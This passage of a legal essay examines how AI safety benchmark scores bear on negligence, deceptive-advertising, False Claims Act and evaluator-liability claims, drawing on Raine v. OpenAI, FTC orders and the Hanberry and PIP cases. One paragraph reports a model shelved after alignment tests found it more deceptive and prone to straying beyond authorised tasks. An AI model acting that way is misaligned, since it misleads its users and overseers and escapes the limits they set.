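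A negligence claim also covers what a developer should have known, so the distinction between feasibility and knowledge is less clear there. If a careful company would have run multi-turn tests in 2024, and those tests would have revealed the problem, OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying it didn't run them. The 2025 score then becomes indirect evidence of what an earlier test would have found. The strength of that evidence depends on how similar the two versions of GPT-4o were.

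Comparing scores from different years can also mislead lawyers. OpenAI warned in August 2026 that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones. The comparison with o4-mini avoids this problem because both scores come from the same table.

A separate rule limits evidence of improvements made after an injury, so that companies aren't discouraged from making them. In federal court, plaintiffs cannot use such improvements to prove negligence or a defect, but they can use them to prove feasibility if the defendant disputes it. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict liability. Jurors in *Raine* might therefore hear about later safeguards as evidence of a design defect, with an instruction not to treat them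 as proof of negligence.

### One result, two uses

Most of the results in *Raine* could help either side.

| Result | How OpenAI could use it | How the Raines could use it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o scores 100% on single prompts | It tested for self-harm, and the model passed | It relied on a test that was too easy and unlike real use |
| GPT-4o scores 73.5% in multi-turn dialogues | It built a harder test and published an unflattering result | The danger was measurable, and OpenAI could have measured it sooner |
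| The moderation tool flags 377 messages | Its detection system worked in most of these conversations | OpenAI had notice of the danger and did not act |
| GPT-5 improves from 80.5% to 89.0% | It keeps making its products safer | A safer design was possible |

The date of the injury can change what a score proves. OpenAI knew about the 73.5% score by August 2025 at the latest, when it published the figure. The score is evidence about feasibility for Adam's parents, but for someone GPT-4o injured that September, it would also be direct evidence that the company knew of the risk and kept the product available.

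Either side can also use unpublished results. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI could cite the decision to show that it takes its tests seriously. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and anyone injured by that model would want to see its predecessor's results. Those results would show that OpenAI had been warned if the newer model shared the weakness. If OpenAI repeated the tests and found that the problem had gone, the results would be some of its best evidence of reasonable care.

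### Reaching the jury without a test

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, has proposed a malfunction doctrine for AI that would make claimants less dependent on this kind of evidence. If an AI system malfunctioned and injured someone, the claimant could reach the jury without separate evidence of what the developer did wrong. This extends an existing rule for ordinary products. If the brakes on a new car fail on the drive home, a jury can infer that the car was defective even if nobody can identify the faulty part.

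The proposal would help claimants who cannot afford experts or obtain a developer's test records. The developer would have to persuade the jury that it had been careful, which would give it a reason to produce those records. A score on a well-designed test would still be useful, but mostly as a defence.

One objection to applying the doctrine to chatbots is that new brakes hardly ever fail unless somebody made a mistake, whereas even a carefully built chatbot sometimes gives a bad response. Suppose the best available chatbot responds dangerously in one in 10,000 conversations about self-harm. In a million such conversations, it will do so about 100 times, and anyone injured as a result could take the developer to a jury, even though no competing chatbot would have done better. They might lose, but the cost of a trial would push the developer to settle even weak claims. A court could reduce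 this problem by limiting the doctrine to failures that careful developers have largely eliminated, but claimants would then need evidence about other developers' products, probably including their benchmark scores.

The doctrine would also fit *Raine* awkwardly. The *First Amended Complaint* describes ChatGPT as "functioning exactly as designed" and Adam's death as the predictable result of deliberate choices. If that is right, nothing malfunctioned, and his parents would still have to prove that the design was defective.

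## False safety scores and careless certification

A developer can break the law by advertising a safety score even if its chatbot never injures anyone. The invented chatbot refused 291 of 300 harmful requests, or 97%, so advertising a 99.9% refusal rate would be false. A claim of 97% would lack support if the developer had never run the test, or had run it on a different version. Advertising the chatbot as "97% safe for teenagers" could mislead parents even though the score is correct, because the test included no conversations with teenagers.

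### What claimants have to prove

American law offers several ways to challenge such a score. The table shows the main ones.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practice | The score was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under federal law; state attorneys general, and often consumers, under state laws |
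| Breach of express warranty | The seller stated a fact about the product, the statement was part of the bargain, and the product did not match it | The buyer, and in some states other people the product injures |
| False Claims Act | The seller knowingly used a false or misleading statement to get federal money, and the statement was material to payment | The Justice Department, or a whistleblower suing on the government's behalf |

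The FTC does not have to prove that an advertiser meant to deceive anyone. It also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it, so a developer that advertises a guessed safety score of 97% breaks the rule even if a later test confirms the score.

Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act. The Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* explains that in 1970 the FTC helped publish a model state law that let consumers claim damages. Within three years, 43 states had adopted some version of it.

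A warranty claim does not depend on what the seller knew or how careful it was. Hurwitz and Lu call standards in deception and warranty cases "representational anchors", a term that fits a score on a named benchmark well. "Refused 97% of requests on test X" is a factual claim that a buyer can check, while "built with safety at its heart" is probably just sales talk. However, it is unsettled whether warranty rules written for goods cover a chatbot subscription, and the seller's terms may limit the buyer to a refund.

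### A detector tested on the wrong text

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), the company took the figure from a test of a model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain-language text but never tested it on either.

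The students had, in effect, done so and had put their results online. On non-academic text, some written by humans and some by AI, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%. It recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

In announcing the case, the FTC called 53% the tool's "accuracy rate", and an official said it did no better than a coin toss. The complaint is more careful, and gives 53.2% as the share of AI-written passages that the model caught. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written passages, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human ones, which no coin would do. Workado's claim was still far too high for marketing copy. But someone wrongly accused of using AI would want to know how often the tool flagged human writing, and neither the advertised figure nor the FTC's headline figure answers that. (One of Workado's web pages boasted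 that the tool was so good it would even flag human writing that sounded robotic.)

Workado settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The FTC made the order final in August 2025. It forbids Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) adds that the company must describe its evidence on its website within a day of making such a claim. The order generally lasts 20 years.

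### The meaning of "zero bias"

IntelliVision, which makes face recognition software for home security products, made marketing claims that conflicted with its NIST test results. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, it told trade customers that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, and it claimed on its website that the software had "zero gender or racial bias". The company had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST's public results showed error rates that varied with sex and region of birth. In December 2023, IntelliVision was outside the top 100 for false non-match rate, which is how often an algorithm fails to recognise two photos of the same person.

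The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it advertised, and had used technology to make variants of the same images. The FTC further alleged that the company had not done enough testing to support its claim that a photo or video could not fool the system. The FTC announced a settlement in December 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reported the final order the following month.

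For AI developers, the most useful part of the case is a statement by Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair soon afterwards. It appears in the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). Ferguson declined to define "bias", which he called open to philosophical and political dispute. But IntelliVision had used the word without explaining it, so he thought the company had to support every meaning a reasonable customer might give it. One of these was equal error rates for each race and sex, which its software did not have.

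"Safe" is at least as vague as "unbiased". A customer could reasonably take "97% safe" to mean that 97% of the chatbot's answers are harmless, that 97% of users come to no harm, or that the chatbot refuses 97% of dangerous requests. A test of 300 requests for help with hurting someone doesn't fully support any of these claims, and it provides no evidence about how many users come to harm. Ferguson was writing only for himself, but his reasoning follows the FTC's long-standing policy on advertising. A developer can avoid the problem by advertising the narrower fact that its chatbot refused 291 of 300 requests of a named type.

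The order also shows what the FTC considers a proper test. Qualified people must conduct and evaluate it objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate. IntelliVision must record its methods, the source and number of images and people, and anything that contradicts the results. If AI developers had to keep similar records, they would find it much harder to test several versions of a model and leave out the bad results.

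Neither company's order required a payment. Workado had charged $49 a month for unlimited use, and its customers got an email about the settlement. A company that breaks a final order can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, by the FTC's figure for 2025, but that does little to discourage a first false claim. (A Supreme Court decision in 2021 made it harder for the FTC to recover customers' money in cases like these.)

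### One serious error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sells generative AI software that summarises hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) reports that the Texas attorney general alleged the company's accuracy claims were deceptive. State law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the settlement included none.

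Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. No court ruled on the figure. The settlement lasts five years, but Pieces can ask the attorney general to end it after one year.

The figure would be extremely hard to support. Pieces would need to check about 300,000 outputs against patients' records and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, by the same calculation as for the 300 refusals. The company would also have to say what it was counting. If the rate applied to individual statements and a typical summary contained 20 of them, as many as one summary in 5,000 could contain a severe error.

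The settlement sensibly requires Pieces, if it advertises a metric or benchmark, to explain what the metric means and how it calculated the result. A hospital could then see whether "severe" includes a wrong drug dose, and whether a doctor or another language model did the checking.

State attorneys general have since also challenged the safety claims of a larger company, OpenAI, in suits filed in October 2026. No court appears to have decided those suits.

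### Cigarettes that behaved differently in a machine

A score can be accurate and still mislead people, as "light" cigarettes show. The FTC's standard test used a smoking machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff every minute. Marlboro Lights produced less tar than ordinary Marlboros in the machine, but smokers could get about as much tar from either because they took bigger puffs of the light ones or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers or lips.

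The FTC knew from the start that people don't smoke the way a machine does, but it allowed companies to publish the figures because it thought they would still help smokers compare brands. The Department of Justice's brief, which supported the smokers suing Philip Morris, argued that the company had known they would not. In 1967 one of its research executives called the machine data "erroneous and misleading". By 1974 the company had built a simulator that could copy an individual's smoking, and a study the next year found that people who normally smoked regular Marlboros took in just as much smoke from Lights. Philip Morris did not give this research to the FTC when the agency asked for evidence in 1983.

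Three Maine smokers sued Philip Morris and its parent company, Altria, under the state's consumer protection law. The New York Times reported that they wanted compensation for overpaying, not for illness. The companies argued that federal law displaced the claim. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four, in December 2008, according to SCOTUSblog's *Altria Group v. Good*. The majority held that neither the federal law on cigarette labels nor the FTC's past decisions prevented smokers from suing over deception.

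The court did not decide that "light" was deceptive, so the smokers still had to prove that the company's words broke Maine's law (Claims Journal, 2008). In 2010 a federal judge refused to let them sue as a class on behalf of other smokers, which matters a lot when each person has lost only a few dollars a carton.

An earlier case went further. Smokers squashed the ventilation channels in Barclay cigarettes, which stayed open in the testing machine, so they got substantially more tar than from other cigarettes with the same rating. In 1985 a federal appeals court agreed with the FTC that advertising Barclay's official result was "although literally true, inherently deceptive".

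A company that advertised a score like GPT-4o's 100% on single prompts about self-harm could face a similar question, because that test was no closer to real use than the smoking machine was. In court, the strength of the comparison would depend on what the company told customers. Philip Morris printed "Lights" on the packet, whereas OpenAI published its scores in a technical document that included the lower multi-turn result.

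*Altria* also weakens the defence that a government approved the test. The FTC had encouraged the use of one machine method for four decades, and companies still had to answer for what they implied about the results. In November 2008, a month before the ruling, the FTC barred them from suggesting that the government endorsed the ratings, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. A developer that passes a NIST test should expect the same responsibility for its advertisements.

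### False scores in government contracts

The False Claims Act poses a greater risk to a company than either FTC order, because a violator owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim. The Act applies when a company sells to the federal government, and federal agencies must now ask language-model vendors for documents that often contain benchmark scores.

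Suppose a vendor tells the benefits agency that its chatbot refuses 97% of dangerous requests, and the agency pays $2 million. The real figure is 80%, and a chatbot with that refusal rate would have been worth $1.2 million. The agency's loss is $800,000, so the vendor could owe three times that, or $2.4 million, plus penalties. If the model cost the agency only $0.42, the vendor would owe almost nothing beyond the penalties.

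The government must show that the vendor knew the score was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly ignored the risk. The Supreme Court decided in 2023 that this depends on what the company actually believed. An engineer's message that "this isn't the version we're selling" would therefore be far more damaging than an expert's later opinion that the test was poor.

The score must also have been material to the government's decision to pay. Labeling requirements as material, as OMB advises, will help prosecutors, but under a 2016 Supreme Court decision the label alone does not prove materiality. If the agency learned that the score was wrong and kept paying, the vendor could argue that the score was not material.

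No published False Claims Act case appears to concern an AI benchmark, but a case about aluminium shows what one might look like. Staff at Sapa Profiles altered the results of strength tests for years, and NASA blamed the company's parts for two failed satellite launches that cost more than $700 million. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $46 million to NASA, the Defense Department and others to resolve criminal charges and civil claims.

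Whistleblowers bring many of these cases and can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Whistleblowing seems well suited to AI testing, because the people who ran the tests can tell if the vendor tried 20 versions and reported the best, which a buyer cannot learn from a system card.

### A magazine's seal on slippery shoes

A tester can also be liable for approving a product carelessly. Zayda Hanberry bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's "Consumers' Guaranty Seal", then slipped on a vinyl floor and was hurt. According to *McCulloch v. Ford Dealers Advertising Assn* (1991), the magazine told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. Hanberry sued its publisher, Hearst, along with others.

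In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), the plaintiff alleged that she had bought a pair of shoes because they carried Hearst's seal. She alleged that Hearst had been paid for the advertising and the use of the seal, and that it had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly. The trial judge dismissed the claim against Hearst, but the California Court of Appeal allowed a claim for negligent misrepresentation to go ahead. Although Hearst had no contract with her, the court held that it owed readers ordinary care because it had lent its reputation to the shoes for its own profit, knowing that readers would rely on it. The court rejected her warranty and strict liability claims, which would have treated Hearst like a manufacturer.

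The court had to assume that her allegations were true, so it never found that the shoes were slippery or that Hearst's testing was bad. Later decisions have kept the rule narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal held that a reader could not sue a magazine that had only carried an advertisement. The court knew of no reported California decision other than *Hanberry* that had held a publisher liable in this way. The law firm Severson & Werson describes a case in which a buyer alleged that poultry had been falsely certified as humanely raised. She could not rely on *Hanberry* because she had suffered no physical injury.

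### The inspector of the breast implants

Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants in Germany in 2008. Two years later, French authorities discovered that the manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), had been filling implants with industrial silicone. She had her implants removed. Because PIP had collapsed, she sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had assessed PIP's quality system. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud.

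Schmitt had to show that TÜV Rheinland owed patients a duty, and that the duty included checking invoices. She did not need to have chosen the implants because of its approval. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not require notified bodies to routinely make surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages when notified bodies failed to meet those obligations.

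Schmitt lost in Germany that June, because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason to suspect PIP. But in another patient's case in 2020, the same court accepted that the rules for notified bodies protect patients and that breaking them can lead to damages. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, though the company maintained that PIP had deceived it too. Courts could therefore apply the same European rules to the same inspector and reach different results, which creates difficulties for patients and for anyone trying to insure an inspector.

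### Who can rely on an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator's position depends on how it is paid and how the developer uses its findings. Companies pay the auditors who certify them under ISO/IEC 42001, and providers pay notified bodies under the AI Act. MLCommons is an association whose members include AI companies. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. Payment doesn't prove that a result is wrong, but in an American court it would help an injured person argue that the evaluator had endorsed the product for gain.

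*Hanberry* fits best where a developer displays a grade to sell its product. Suppose a parent in California pays for a chatbot because its page carries an evaluator's child-safety seal, and the chatbot tells the child to mix two cleaning products that together give off poisonous gas. If the evaluator had charged for the seal and tested only ten conversations, the family would have a plausible claim against the evaluator. They would still have to prove that a careful test would have revealed the danger and that they would not have used the chatbot without the seal.

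Most people hurt by a chatbot would find this much harder. Someone who uses a free chatbot has probably never heard of its evaluator, and the victim of a poisoning planned with a chatbot's help may never have used one. American law offers them another route. An evaluator that takes on safety work it should recognise as necessary to protect other people can be liable if the developer relies on that work and somebody gets hurt. In 1967, a federal judge in Delaware used this principle to let a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher pursue a claim against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design. Someone injured because of a chatbot might similarly argue that the developer released it because the evaluator had passed it.

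Disclaimers weaken such claims. A reader who treated METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report as a guarantee would be ignoring the limits METR stated in it. A disclaimer does less to weaken a claim when a seal has "tested for safety" in large letters and the exclusions are on another website, because customers are meant to rely on the seal. The evaluator's contract with the developer may also limit what the developer can claim from the evaluator, but that limit would not normally bind an injured person who was not a party to the contract.

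What counts as careful work should depend on the evaluator's access. An evaluator that can only send messages through a public interface cannot discover that the developer's own tests went badly, but it can discover that the model it received answers differently from the one on sale. The rule in Schmitt's case would be fair here because it requires evaluators to follow up warning signs but not to assume fraud.

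### Making evaluators pay

The argument for holding evaluators liable is that the developer usually chooses the evaluator and would rather have a pass than an accurate result. An evaluator that loses customers by being strict will be tempted to be lenient if it faces no penalty for it. Evaluator liability matters most when the developer cannot pay damages, as PIP could not. This is more likely with a small company that sells a therapy chatbot than with OpenAI or Google.

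Liability could drive evaluators to stop working. Suppose an evaluator charges $200,000 to test a chatbot with ten million users and has a 1% chance of facing a $50 million judgment. The expected cost of that judgment is $500,000, which is more than the fee. Large evaluators might raise their fees, and small non-profits might drop out. Firms with no assets might carry on as before, because they have nothing for a court to take. The worst outcome would be for only the careless firms to remain.

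Capping the evaluator's liability at ten times its fee would help. The expected cost in this example would fall to $20,000, but an evaluator caught approving a chatbot carelessly would still lose $2 million. The developer would remain liable for the rest of the damages. Compulsory insurance would cover damages that evaluators couldn't pay themselves, and the AI Act already requires notified bodies to have liability insurance unless the state takes on their liability.

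I would be much more cautious about extending liability to researchers who publish results without charging for them or allowing their use in advertising. These researchers don't gain a sale from a favourable result, and the threat of a lawsuit could easily stop them from publishing. *Hanberry* draws roughly the right line, because Hearst was liable for selling its approval of the shoes rather than for merely expressing an opinion about them.

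Liability might even improve evaluators' access. Developers can currently offer an evaluator a few days with a model and no internal test records, and an evaluator that wants the work may accept. An evaluator that could owe $2 million for missing an obvious fault would have good reason to insist on more time and the records, or to refuse to issue a seal.
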